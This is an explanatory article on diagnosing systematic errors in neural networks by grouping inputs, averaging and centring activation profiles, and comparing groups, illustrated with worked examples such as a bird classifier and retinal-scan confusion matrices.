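# Group-level analysis of neural network activations for diagnosing systematic errors

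## What does it mean to analyse activations by group?

Group-level analysis of activations is a method for studying why a neural network fails on a whole kind of input. An analyst sorts inputs into groups, records the activations (the numbers the network computes internally) for each input, summarises each group's activations and compares the summaries. The aim is to find what the failing inputs' activations have in common. The method's central step comes from the recording of brain activity, and researchers have used the method on networks that process images, speech and text.

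### Networks and their activations

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, a recording or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many units called neurons. A neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight set during training, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, for example one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. A layer of 512 neurons therefore produces a list of 512 activations for each input, called the layer's activation vector. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018), a survey of visual tools for studying networks, describes each neuron as one dimension of a space and each input as a point in it. Inputs with similar activations lie close together.

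Image networks often also organise activations into feature maps. A convolutional network slides a small filter across the whole picture, producing a grid of activations, the feature map, that shows where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. In a language model, a neuron outputs a separate activation at every token (a word or a piece of one), so the analyst has to decide where to read it. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) reads the neurons of a code-writing model at the first token of the construct under study, such as the "for" that opens a loop.

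A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A misclassification occurs when its answer differs from the label, which is the answer the data set records as correct. An embedding is a vector that represents an input. It can be an activation vector from the network under study or come from a different model.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the first network's activation vectors. It represents each vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called a sparse autoencoder feature and ideally stands for one concept. In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic extracted more than 4,000 features from one layer of 512 neurons.

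### Why accuracy and single examples fall short

In an invented example, a classifier names the species of birds in photographs and gets 950 of 1,000 test images right. Sixty of the images show birds behind wire mesh in aviaries, and 40 of the 50 errors are among those 60.

| Images | Number | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind mesh | 60 | 40 | 33% |
| All others | 940 | 10 | 99% |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

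If the errors were spread evenly, about three of them would fall among the mesh pictures. Forty did, which is a systematic error, a failure that recurs on inputs sharing some property. The overall accuracy doesn't reveal it, since a classifier with 50 scattered mistakes would also score 95%. Breaking the results down by group exposes the problem but doesn't explain the mechanism behind it. Krug (2024) points out in *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks* that performance figures show that a model does its task, but not how.

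Suppose the analyst opens one of the failures, which shows a heron behind mesh, at dusk, with its legs out of frame. Any of these properties might have caused the error. A saliency map, which marks the parts of an input that most affect the output, might highlight the mesh, but the analyst would still not know whether the mesh is just as prominent in the 20 mesh pictures that the classifier got right. Some saliency maps are also unreliable. Krug cites an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which certain kinds of map barely changed after the experimenters replaced the network's weights with random values.

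A few individual failures are sometimes enough to diagnose a systematic error. Hohman and colleagues describe a network that estimated population from satellite images and went badly wrong in three places, which turned out to be an army base, a national laboratory and Walt Disney World. All three are full of buildings but have no registered residents. Someone found the pattern by comparing the three failures and seeing on a map what they shared. Often the pattern is harder to see. The same survey reports a study of object detectors in which misclassified images, redrawn from the features the detector used, looked deceptively like correct detections. Audio is harder still, since few people can read a spectrogram, which plots a recording's frequencies over time. Comparing activations across groups does not require anyone to interpret the input by eye.

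### The four steps

1. Choose the groups. A group is any set of inputs that the analyst treats together, and the whole set of groups under comparison is the grouping. For the bird classifier, the grouping could be mesh pictures against all others. It could also be the 40 mesh failures against the 20 mesh successes. Both of those groups contain mesh, so a difference between them has to come from something else.

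2. Record the activations. The analyst runs every input through the trained network once and stores the activation vectors of one or more layers. The network itself does not change. Krug recommends taking each layer's output after the nonlinear function, and skipping layers that merely rescale the output of the layer before, since they add no information.

3. Summarise each group. The simplest summary is the average. Sixty vectors of 512 numbers become one vector of 512 numbers, the group's activation profile. Whatever is peculiar to one picture tends to cancel out, and what the pictures share remains. This works badly for a group whose members have little in common. Krug gives the example of musical instruments, which vary so much that averaging removes the characteristic features along with the incidental ones.

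4. Compare the summaries. Some neurons are highly active for every input and would dominate the profile of any group. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (2022) therefore subtracts the average over all groups from each group's own average, which leaves the places where a group stands out. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) applies much the same procedure to look for bias that involves combinations of personal attributes.

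Suppose the comparison shows that one neuron averages 2.9 over the mesh pictures and 0.3 over the rest. The analyst might hypothesise that something in the mesh pictures activates this neuron and that its activity contributes to the network's wrong answers on them. But the neuron may be responding to the dull light in aviaries rather than the wire, and it may have no influence on the output. Krug similarly cautions that a network whose activations for images of people differ by skin colour does not necessarily discriminate in its output. To find out, the analyst has to intervene, for example by editing the mesh out of the photographs or switching the neuron off.

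Comparing groups can also give reason to doubt a network before anyone has counted its errors. People expect a cat and a lion to resemble each other more than either resembles an elephant, and a spoken "a" to be closer to an "e" than to a "t". Krug argues that if a speech recogniser's activations do not follow that pattern, it is doubtful that the system relies on real acoustic concepts. This is weaker evidence than a concentration of errors, because a network might sort sounds accurately in a way no listener would have predicted.

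Summarising activations loses detail, as Hohman and colleagues acknowledge. If a neuron's activation is 6 for half of a group and 0 for the other half, its average is 3, even though no input produces that value.

### Where the method comes from

The averaging step comes from neurophysiology. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up the brain's response to a touch or a flash of light, but the response is tiny compared with its continuous background activity. *Seventy years since the invention of the averaging technique in Neurophysiology* (Hernández Fustes, Kay and colleagues, 2021) describes how the English physiologist George Dawson addressed this problem. In 1947 Dawson repeatedly stimulated a nerve in volunteers' arms with electricity and photographed the resulting traces on top of one another, each lined up with its stimulus. One photograph superimposes 50 responses. Activity that came at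 the same moment every time exposed the film heavily in one place, while random activity left only a faint haze. By 1951 Dawson had a machine that summed the responses using a bank of capacitors.

The averaged curve is now called the event-related potential. If the background is random and independent from one trial to the next, averaging *n* trials shrinks it by a factor of √*n*, while the response to the stimulus keeps its size. Averaging fifty trials therefore reduces the background about sevenfold.

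Krug carried the idea over to neural networks. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps* (2019) already credits event-related potentials as the inspiration and averages a speech recogniser's activations over all inputs containing the same speech sound or written character. But an ordinary trained network gives the same activations each time it receives the same input, so there is no measurement noise to remove by repeating a trial. The average has to run over different inputs, which cancels out the variation between them. For a speech sound, this variation includes differences between speakers and between ways of pronouncing it.

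Averaging a network's activations removes real information about the inputs, whereas the brain researcher assumes that averaging removes only noise. Some of the lost information may be what the analyst needs for diagnosis. For example, an average over all 60 mesh pictures discards whatever separates the 40 failures from the 20 successes.

Two requirements for analysing brain recordings also apply to neural networks. The first is that the feature of interest has to sit in a comparable place in each input, just as brain researchers line up their recordings at the stimulus, or averaging will blur it away. The second concerns confounders, which are properties that differ between the groups and explain the difference in activity without being the cause the analyst has in mind. Skukies, Schepers and Ehinger (2025), in *Brain responses vary in duration*, simulate a standard experiment in which people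 press one button for a rare target and another for a common distractor, and tend to react faster to the distractors. Plain averaging produced several spurious differences between targets and distractors. Once the analysis accounted for reaction time and the overlap between successive responses, the differences in reaction time explained the effect. Adding trials would not have helped, because the confounder is present in all of them, just as more aviary photographs would not help the bird analyst if aviaries are always dim.

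The comparison with the brain should not go much further. Krug describes the link as mostly narrative and notes that other fields also average aligned data, for instance to reduce noise in images. When neuroscientists saw network activity drawn in the style of a brain map, they tended to interpret parts of the map as real brain areas, although the two do not correspond.

A second line of work came from visual analytics, the design of interactive displays for exploring data. By 2018 engineers were testing models on groups of inputs as well as on favourite single examples, and Hohman and colleagues gave "groups of instances" its own heading in their survey. They valued this approach because it lets users compare how activations are distributed in different groups, which may come from different classes. ActiVis, a system used at Facebook, was built around such comparisons. Hohman and colleagues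 also noted that useful groups of images or texts can be hard to define.

According to Wilam, interpretability research has since largely moved from reading neurons directly to reading a second model trained on their activations, such as a sparse autoencoder or a probe (a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activations). Wilam defends direct reading because it needs no second trained model, and because researchers can remove the neurons it identifies to test what they do. The four steps are the same in either case, since a vector of sparse autoencoder features can be averaged and compared just as a vector of neuron activations can.

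### Grouping inputs and grouping neurons

Group-level analysis, in the sense used here, groups inputs, while some research that sounds similar groups neurons. In a table of activations with one row for each input and one column for each neuron, grouping inputs combines rows and grouping neurons combines columns. Averaging the activations for 60 mesh pictures, for example, turns 60 rows into one, still with a separate column for each neuron.

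*On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (2021) is an example of the latter. For each class, it selects the neurons in a layer with the highest average activation and links them in pairs. Each link is weighted by the number of inputs for which both neurons exceed their own class averages, so strongly linked neurons are often active together. Neurocartography, an interactive tool that Krug discusses, similarly clusters feature maps that respond to the same parts of the same images. These methods show which parts of a network act together, but they do not by themselves identify the inputs on which the network fails.

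Krug's topographic maps combine grouping inputs with arranging neurons. The method first averages activations over each group of inputs, then places neurons with similar activity next to each other on a flat surface. Each group's profile appears as coloured regions, so readers can compare two groups at a glance. The arrangement only makes the profiles easier to read and doesn't affect which inputs go into each average.

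## How are examples grouped by label, error or known feature?

The simplest groups come from facts that an analyst has before examining any activations: each input's label, the network's answer, and anything else that has been recorded about the input or can be determined from it. In Krug's strict sense, a grouping places every input in the data set in exactly one group. An analyst with a labelled test set can form two such groupings for any classifier, one by true class (the input's label) and one by predicted class (the network's answer).

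### True class and predicted class

The two groupings differ only on the inputs the network misclassifies. A confusion matrix shows where these errors occur by counting the inputs for every combination of true and predicted class. In *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification*, Sherifi, Halili and Kasa-Halili (2026) trained a network to sort cross-sectional scans of the retina into four classes: CNV (abnormal blood vessel growth), DME (fluid build-up caused by diabetes), drusen (small deposits) and normal. The network correctly classified 95% of 10,933 test scans. The matrix below gives their counts, with the errors added up in both directions.

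| True class | Predicted CNV | Predicted DME | Predicted drusen | Predicted normal | Errors by true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNV | 3,478 | 89 | 176 | 3 | 268 |
| DME | 14 | 1,101 | 13 | 33 | 60 |
| Drusen | 18 | 4 | 852 | 13 | 35 |
| Normal | 5 | 79 | 96 | 4,959 | 180 |
| Errors by predicted class | 37 | 172 | 285 | 49 | 543 |

Drusen has the fewest errors of any class when counted by true class but the most when counted by predicted class. The network correctly labels 96% of drusen scans, but only 75% of its drusen predictions are right.

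To find out why the network missed some drusen scans, an analyst would group errors by true class and compare the 35 missed scans with the 852 classified correctly. To find out why it misclassified other scans as drusen, the analyst would group errors by predicted class and compare those 285 scans with the same 852. The second comparison matters more for this network because it covers over half of all the errors.

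The reverse can easily happen. In an example from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a classifier misses 137 of 150 trucks but calls only 5 other pictures trucks, so nearly all the truck errors are in the true-class group. The textbook reduces a larger confusion matrix to "truck or not", which hides any errors among the other classes, because a picture of something else counts as correct if the classifier did not answer "truck".

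Whether errors are grouped by true class or predicted class can also determine which remedy an engineer tries. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) studied networks trained on randomly cropped photographs. Cropping raises average accuracy but lowers it for some classes. A tight crop of a car may show little more than a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to predict "car" when shown a wheel. Grouping by true class puts these errors under "wheel". Earlier researchers had therefore cropped only the classes that benefited, but accuracy on the other classes kept falling. Kirichenko and colleagues instead adjusted the cropping for classes with increasing false positives, such as "car", and accuracy on the affected classes rose by 2.5%.

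Raw counts by predicted class can be misleading because they depend on how common the other classes are. Kirichenko and colleagues use a confusion rate, the share of one class's images that the network assigns to a particular other class. The network labels only 1.9% of normal retinas as drusen, but the test set has almost six normal scans for every drusen scan, so this rate produces 96 errors. If the classes were equally large and the confusion rates stayed the same, about 93% of the drusen predictions would be right instead of 75%.

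### Correct and wrong groups

To compare failures with successes, the analyst splits each class in two. Krug defines the correct and wrong groups for a predicted class *c* as follows, where pred(*x*) is the network's answer for input *x* and lbl(*x*) is its label:

- Correct group: all *x* with pred(*x*) = *c* and lbl(*x*) = *c*
- Wrong group: all *x* with pred(*x*) = *c* and lbl(*x*) ≠ *c*

For drusen, these are the groups of 852 and 285 scans. In later experiments with deliberately mislabelled data, Krug splits by true class instead. The correct group stays the same, but the wrong group contains the inputs with lbl(*x*) = *c* and pred(*x*) ≠ *c*, which for drusen are the 35 missed scans. "The wrong group for drusen" is therefore ambiguous unless the analyst says which split is meant. Both splits give 20 groups for a ten-class problem.

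A coarser option is to pool the errors of all classes. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that looks for simple rules linking a layer's activations to a group, such as "neuron 3 is on and neuron 7 is off". Users can group inputs by predicted class, by correct or wrong across the whole data set, or by class for the correct inputs with all errors in one extra group. Pooling gives the largest possible error group, but it may combine unrelated failures. In the paper's example with handwritten digits, one rule for the pooled errors covered 54 training images and caught only 30% of the errors on held-out test images.

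All of these splits assume that the labels are right. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Kirichenko and colleagues first counted 83 classes that lost more than four points of accuracy under strong cropping. The number fell to 37 when they used newer annotations that accept several correct labels for one picture, because some of the apparent errors had been reasonable answers.

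### Cells of the confusion matrix

The finest division by error treats each cell of the confusion matrix as a group. In Krug's definition, the group for predicted class *p* and true class *l* contains all *x* with pred(*x*) = *p* and lbl(*x*) = *l*. The 285 false drusen predictions then separate into 176 CNV scans, 96 normal scans and 13 DME scans. Separating them matters because an average over all 285 would mostly describe the CNV scans, and the network may misclassify normal scans as drusen for a different reason.

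Krug needed this finer division after training a digit classifier on data in which most zeros were mislabeled as ones. Splitting the test zeros only into correct and wrong could not show which false label had been used, so Krug grouped the zeros classified as ones separately.

Each pair of classes has two cells in a confusion matrix, one for each direction of error, and their rates can differ a good deal. The retinal network misclassifies 4.7% of CNV scans as drusen but only 2.0% of drusen scans as CNV. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) treats the two directions separately when diagnosing a text classifier. A language model receives notes on many queries that belong to label A but that the classifier assigned to B. The model is told to ignore one-off details, find recurring signals and write a rule for telling A from B. The method uses the queries' wording rather than activations, but it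 groups errors by the same cells.

Published confusion matrices differ in layout. Sherifi and colleagues put the true classes in the rows, while Mehta, Portillo and colleagues (2020), in *Sampling for Deep Learning Model Diagnosis*, put the predicted classes there. Checking the layout keeps readers from mistaking misses for false alarms.

The main drawback of cells is that there are so many of them. A classifier with *C* classes has *C*(*C* − 1) error cells:

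| Classes | Error cells |
|---|---|
| 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 90 |
| 100 | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 |

If a 100-class network gets 9,000 of 10,000 test images right, its 1,000 errors can fill at most 1,000 of the 9,900 error cells in the confusion matrix, so at least 8,900 are empty. Real errors tend to cluster in a few cells, which makes those cells large enough to use. In the retinal matrix, the three largest of the 12 error cells hold two thirds of the errors. The smallest holds only three scans, so its average mainly reflects those particular scans rather than the type of error.

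The shortage is worse for accurate networks because they make fewer errors. The digit classifier that Mehta and colleagues tested made 107 errors on 10,000 images, an average of just over one for each of its 90 error cells. To save storage, they also wanted to record activations for only about 5% of the images. A random sample of 500 contained one error. Sampling each cell in proportion to its size raised that to 11, and their preferred method, which favours images near the boundaries between classes, raised it to 85. If a cell is still too small, the analyst can collect more data or go back to using a single group for all of the class's errors.

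### Metadata, sensitive attributes and filters

Examples can be grouped by features other than the classes the network was trained on. Many data sets include metadata, recorded facts about each input that the network neither receives nor predicts. Krug used such metadata to group a speech recogniser's activations by speech sound, even though the network outputs letters.

Sensitive attributes such as race, gender and age can define groups in the same way. To look for bias in a general image-recognition network, Krug drew 500 face photographs for each category from FairFace, a data set balanced across these attributes. Krug also made groups of randomly chosen faces to estimate how much groups differ by chance. The recorded categories limit what such a comparison can detect. FairFace lists only two genders and puts everyone over 70 in one age band. Krug examined each attribute separately and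 recommended that others study combinations. For instance, combining the seven race categories with the two genders gives 14 groups.

If nobody has recorded the relevant property, the analyst can sometimes write a filter for it. *ACTIVIS* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool used at Facebook that made one group per class by default. Users could also define groups by label, predicted label, output score, numerical attribute or the text itself, with conditions such as "age over 20" or "contains the word 'where'". Images are harder to filter, so developers could use a separate object detector, for example to select all images that contain dogs.

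In an invented example of filtering, a user's network sorts questions into six categories. It puts many questions that ask for a number in the category for descriptions, and the user notices that these often begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" The user then groups all questions that begin this way. Their average activations show no clear pattern, which suggests to the user that the network has not learned to distinguish the different kinds of "What is" question.

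This evidence is fairly weak because the group mixes several true classes, whose patterns may cancel out in the average. It would be more informative to combine the filter with the labels and compare the "What is" questions about numbers that the network got wrong with those it got right. One advantage of a filter over an error group is that it needs no labels, so the analyst can apply it to new inputs whose correct answers are unknown.

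### Complete, incomplete and overlapping groupings

A complete grouping, in Krug's strict sense, is the natural starting point when the analyst has no particular suspicion, because it puts every example in exactly one group. Krug also allows two looser kinds of grouping.

An incomplete grouping leaves some inputs out. This can make the analysis faster, since a random subset of a group with thousands of similar members has nearly the same average as the whole group. With speech sounds, Krug found that the number of examples needed hardly depended on the size of the group, and so suggests taking a fixed number from each. Leaving out a whole group can also make small differences between the others easier to see. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 2.0 for crows, 2.4 for ravens and 8.0 for ducks. Compared with the average of all three groups, about 4.1, crows and ravens both look strongly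 below normal. Without the ducks, the average drops to 2.2, so crows are slightly below it and ravens slightly above, although the gap between them is still 0.4. Incomplete groupings also let an analyst compare a few hand-picked sets of inputs to answer a specific question.

Groups can overlap, so that one input belongs to several. This suits hierarchical labels, such as dogs and individual breeds, and pictures with more than one correct label. It also suits groups defined by filters, since a question can both begin with "What is" and ask for a number. ACTIVIS represents overlapping groups in a table with a row for each input and a column for each group, so one input can have entries in several columns.

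Overlapping groups tend to look alike because they share members. Krug argues that this similarity is still accurate, since the shared inputs do belong to both groups. But the overlap makes contrasts look smaller. If poodles make up 30% of the dog pictures, the poodle average differs from the average for all dogs by only 70% as much as it differs from the average for the other dogs. Comparing poodles with the other dogs is a better way to find out what is special about them.

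### Which groups practitioners have compared

Mehta and colleagues searched published work on debugging neural networks and listed seven representative queries, which differ in the groups they involve.

| Inputs | What the analyst wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Every class | The average activation of each neuron in a layer |
| All errors together | The most active neurons in a layer |
| Wrong and correct inputs of one class | The average activations in the last hidden layer |
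| Inputs of class *a* classified as *b* | The most active neurons in the last convolutional layer |
| One class | How similar the network's final scores are to an earlier layer's activations |
| Two classes | Whether the network learns one faster than the other |
| The same data in two networks | How similar the networks' activations are |

According to Mehta and colleagues, practitioners typically start by comparing sets of misclassified inputs with correctly classified inputs from each class. They use the differences to choose which neurons and individual inputs to examine more closely.

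The list is a sample of the literature up to 2020, not a survey of practitioners. Several of its queries come from papers on visualisation tools, so it partly reflects what those tools could do. It contains no groups based on metadata, but this is weak evidence of how common such groups were. Mehta and colleagues left out analyses that need extra annotations because their two data sets had none. Kahng and colleagues designed ACTIVIS with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook, some of whom preferred to examine groups defined by properties such as an article's topic or publication date. Some also kept their own collections of test cases, and one engineer wanted the tool to suggest interesting groups automatically.

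## How is a group's activity summarised and compared with another's?

Researchers usually summarise a group by averaging each neuron's activation across the group. These averages need some preparation before they can be compared fairly with another group's, and for some groups the mean is the wrong summary.

### The group mean

Let *A*(*x*) be a layer's activation vector for input *x*, and |*G*| the number of inputs in group *G*. The group's activation profile is

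*p*(*G*) = (1/|*G*|) Σ *A*(*x*), with the sum running over every *x* in *G*.

Kahng and colleagues compute all of a layer's profiles at once with a matrix multiplication. The membership matrix *S* is the table of inputs (rows) and groups (columns) described earlier, with a 1 where the input belongs to the group and a 0 elsewhere. The activation matrix *A* has a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Each row of the product *S*ᵀ*A* (the transpose of *S* times *A*) is the sum of one group's activation vectors, and dividing it by the size of the group gives the mean.

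In an invented example, a layer has two neurons and receives four pictures. Two mesh pictures have the activation vectors [2, 0] and [4, 2], and the other two pictures have [0, 3] and [2, 5]. The rows of *S*ᵀ*A* are the group sums, [6, 2] and [2, 8]. Dividing each sum by two, the number of pictures in each group, gives the profiles [3, 1] and [1, 4]. An input that belongs to two groups counts towards both sums.

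For a fixed number of groups and neurons, the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of inputs. Kahng and colleagues found that the computation takes about as long as testing the model, and they tried it on a data set with 5 million training examples. The analyst can calculate each group's mean from a running total and a count, without storing every activation vector, which saves a lot of space. Mehta and colleagues put the activations from ten training experiments with a 22-layer image network at 350 gigabytes.

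### Centring the profiles

Subtracting a reference vector *r* from a profile gives the centred profile, *c*(*G*) = *p*(*G*) − *r*. A value of 0.5 means that the neuron is on average 0.5 more active for this group than for the reference. Krug describes two possible references:

- The input mean is the average activation vector over all inputs.
- The profile mean is the average of the group profiles, so each group counts equally whatever its size.

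The profile mean and the input mean are identical if every input belongs to exactly one group and all groups are the same size. Krug uses the profile mean by default, partly because it takes less computation and partly because a very large group shifts the input mean towards its own profile.

Krug illustrates centring with three imaginary groups and two neurons. The profile mean is [1.47, 1.40].

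| Group | Profile | Centred profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1.0, 1.2] | [−0.47, −0.20] |
| 2 | [2.0, 1.0] | [0.53, −0.40] |
| 3 | [1.4, 2.0] | [−0.07, 0.60] |

The centred values make it easier to see what is unusual about each group. Group 3, for example, has unusually high activity in the second neuron and close to average activity in the first.

Centring also affects some measures of the distance between two groups. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two profiles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two profiles, each drawn as an arrow from the origin. It is 0 when the arrows point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

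| Pair of groups | Euclidean distance, before and after centring | Cosine distance before | Cosine distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.020 | 0.084 | 1.499 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.894 | 0.004 | 1.290 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.166 | 0.121 | 1.685 |

Centring moves every profile by the same amount, so Euclidean distances stay the same. Cosine distances grow because they depend on where the profiles lie relative to the origin. Many networks replace negative values with zero, so the cosine distance between their raw profiles cannot exceed 1. After centring, the profiles surround the origin and cosine distances can range from 0 to 2. Krug considers this an advantage because it makes the groups easier to tell apart.

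However, part of the increase is automatic, because profiles centred on their mean always sum to zero and so have to point away from one another. If *k* centred profiles have equal length, the average cosine between them is −1/(*k* − 1), since the squared length of their sum is zero. The average cosine distance is therefore 1.5 for three groups and 1.11 for ten, whatever the network has learned. The three distances in the example average 1.49.

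With only two groups, the centred profiles are (*p*(1) − *p*(2))/2 and (*p*(2) − *p*(1))/2. These are exact opposites, so their cosine distance is 2 even if the groups are almost identical. Dropping group 3 from the example raises the cosine distance between groups 1 and 2 from 1.499 to 2, although neither group has changed. When Krug drew an image network's activity for women's and men's faces, the two pictures were almost the inverse of each other, which Krug notes is expected with a binary grouping. An analyst who compares only failures with successes should therefore look at the size of the difference and ignore that the profiles are opposites.

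Krug also equates the cosine distance between centred profiles with Pearson correlation distance, but the two can differ. Pearson correlation subtracts each profile's average over the neurons, whereas centring subtracts each neuron's average over the groups. The example has only two neurons, and groups 1 and 3 are both more active in the second, so their Pearson distance is 0, while their centred cosine distance is 1.290.

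A table of pairwise distances becomes hard to read when there are many groups, so Krug sorts it by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between two clusters is the largest distance between a member of one and a member of the other. With Euclidean distance, groups 1 and 3 merge first, at a distance of 0.894, and group 2 joins them at 1.166.

Clusters can be well separated without matching known categories. Krug and Stober (2020), in *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, clustered the profiles of speech sounds in each layer of an 11-layer speech recogniser. They scored the clusters by how much closer sounds were to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. The ninth layer scored highest, but its clusters were large and did not match the known families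 of sounds. Clusters matching those families appeared from the tenth layer on.

### Aligning inputs before averaging

Network inputs, like brain recordings, have to be lined up before averaging. If a bird is at the top left of one photograph and the bottom right of the next, averaging smears the activity it evokes across the feature map. Krug demonstrated this with MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Krug placed each digit at a random position in an empty 56 by 56 pixel image, and no digit was recognisable in the resulting averages.

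Krug's remedy is to line up the inputs at the position that matters most to the network's answer:

1. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to each activation in the layer. The gradient measures how much the score would change if the activation changed slightly.
2. Find the position where the absolute gradient is largest, after averaging over the feature maps.
3. Shift the activations so that this position is in the centre, cropping them on one side and filling the other side with zeros.
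4. Average the shifted activations over the group.

Images need shifting in both dimensions, but speech only along the time axis. Shifting along the list of neurons would be a mistake, because a column of the table would no longer stand for one neuron. Krug and Stober multiply the gradient by the activation before looking for the peak, because the gradient can be large even for an inactive neuron.

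After alignment, the averages of most of the displaced digits showed recognisable shapes, but the 7s and 9s were exceptions. The network relied on the foot of some 7s and on the upper corner of others, so their average looked like two overlapping 7s. The average of the 9s remained unrecognisable. Krug suspects the network had learned to recognise the digits 0 to 8 and to call everything else a 9, which would leave no feature of the 9s to align.

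Speech allowed a stricter test because the TIMIT recordings are labelled with the time of each speech sound. Krug checked how often the sound a network predicted actually occurred at the alignment point.

| Network | Centre, before alignment | Alignment point | Within 16 ms of alignment point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | 3.7% | 59.3% | 80.3% |
| 12 layers | 3.6% | 38.8% | 58.6% |

The best possible score was 93.6%, because in the remaining cases the predicted sound did not occur in the excerpt. Krug attributes the deeper network's worse result to overfitting, meaning it had memorised details of its training recordings. It did make fewer errors than the shallow network in training and more in testing, but the difference in testing was small (15.8 against 15.1 per recording). The deeper network also takes in a longer stretch of sound, so it can use clues from more places.

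This dependence on the network complicates diagnosis. A network is most likely to be relying on the wrong part of the input when it fails, so alignment may be least consistent for the failing inputs. Poor alignment could then blur the failing group's profile. Krug recommends using data that is already aligned, or positions from an independent source, and using gradients only when neither is available. Speech researchers still use gradients to locate sounds. *Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model* (2026) compares the size of the gradient at each moment of a recording to find the stretch of speech that corresponds to each piece of the transcript.

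Another option is to discard position. *Summit* (2019), which presents an interactive tool for studying image classifiers, keeps only the largest value in each feature map, which records how strongly a pattern occurs but not where. For language models, analysts usually read activations at a fixed place in the text. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), for example, uses the last token of each sentence.

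### Weighting by relevance to the prediction

A neuron can be much more active for one group than for the others but have little influence on the answer. Krug and Stober therefore multiply each centred activation by a weight between 0 and 1. To get the weights, they average the gradients over the group and rescale them so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. Krug's later version averages absolute gradients, so that positive and negative effects on the score don't cancel out.

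Suppose three neurons have the centred profile [3.0, 1.0, −2.0] and average absolute gradients of [0.1, 0.5, 0.3]. The weights are [0, 1, 0.5], so the weighted profile is [0, 1.0, −1.0], and the first neuron, which had the largest centred value, is reduced to zero.

In the speech recogniser, weighting removed the parts of the sound pattern for "t" that the prediction did not depend on. The weighted profiles also fell to zero well before the edges of the time window, so Krug and Stober conclude that the network was not using the whole window and could be made smaller.

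Weighted profiles are harder to compare across groups because each group's weights are rescaled separately. A weight of 1 marks the most relevant neuron for that group, but the amount of influence it represents can differ between groups. Two groups with identical activations can also have different weighted profiles because their gradients differ, so it helps to compare the unweighted profiles too. The gradient describes only the effect of a very small change in a neuron's activation, so it cannot replace an experiment that switches the neuron off.

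### How many examples a stable average needs

Krug averaged random subsets of handwritten digit images, using subsets of different sizes, and compared the results with the averages over all images, about 6,000 per digit. The results for the digit 0, judged by eye, were as follows.

| Images | Subset whose average resembled the full average |
|---|---|
| Digits centred in a larger image | About 60 (1%), indistinguishable |
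| Digits at random positions, aligned by gradient | About 110 (1.8%), very similar; 600 (10%), indistinguishable |
| Digits at random positions, not aligned | About 3,400 (56.2%), similar |

The average needs more examples when the inputs in a group vary more. For example, the digit 2, which people write in more varied ways than 0, needed more examples. One sentence in Krug's summary of the experiment mistakenly states the reverse, but the reported results are consistent.

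Numerical measurements over 100 random subsets of each size gave the same order for the three kinds of image, but the gap between the aligned and unaligned digits was much smaller than it looked. Krug explains that unaligned digits average to values near zero, so their errors are also small in absolute terms. Relative to those values, the errors were substantially larger. The cosine distances between unaligned digits also needed many more examples to settle.

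For the speech sounds in TIMIT, group size hardly mattered, although the groups ranged from 99 to 23,556 examples. Krug also found no relation between the number of examples needed and the variation within a group. That is weak evidence against the pattern in the digits, because the variation within each speech group was nearly the same.

Both findings fit the √*n* rule from brain recordings. If a neuron's activations have standard deviation *s* within a group, their mean over *n* randomly chosen inputs has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. The error therefore depends on the spread and the number of inputs sampled, and the size of the group matters only when the sample is a large part of it.

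An analyst usually can't choose how many inputs an error group contains. The retinal network described earlier missed 35 drusen scans and classified 852 correctly. If activations vary equally in both groups, the profile of the missed scans is about five times as uncertain as the profile of the correct ones. Much of the apparent difference between the two profiles may therefore be noise in the smaller group.

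Neurons' average activations are easier to estimate from a sample of inputs than their ranking by activity. Mehta and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a sample for diagnosis. Even a crude method estimated average activations with less than 10% error, but did poorly at identifying the most active neurons. With their best method, a 5% sample recovered 98% of the 100 most active neurons in a digit classifier, but only 70% in a galaxy classifier. The galaxy network was about ten times larger, and its sample contained 105 images, compared with 500 for the digit network.

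### When the mean hides the pattern

Suppose a network fails on 40 mesh pictures for two different reasons. Twenty of them produce the activations [6, 0] in a pair of neurons and the other 20 produce [0, 6]. The 20 mesh pictures that the network gets right all produce [3, 3]. The failures and the successes both have the profile [3, 3], which centring reduces to [0, 0]. An analyst who compared only means would conclude that these neurons are unrelated to the failures, although their activations separate failures from successes perfectly.

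| Summary | 40 failures | 20 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | [3, 3] | [3, 3] |
| Distribution of each neuron's activations | Half at 0, half at 6 | All at 3 |
| Share of pictures with activation above 4 | 50% for each neuron | 0% for each neuron |
| Covariance of the two neurons | −9 | 0 |

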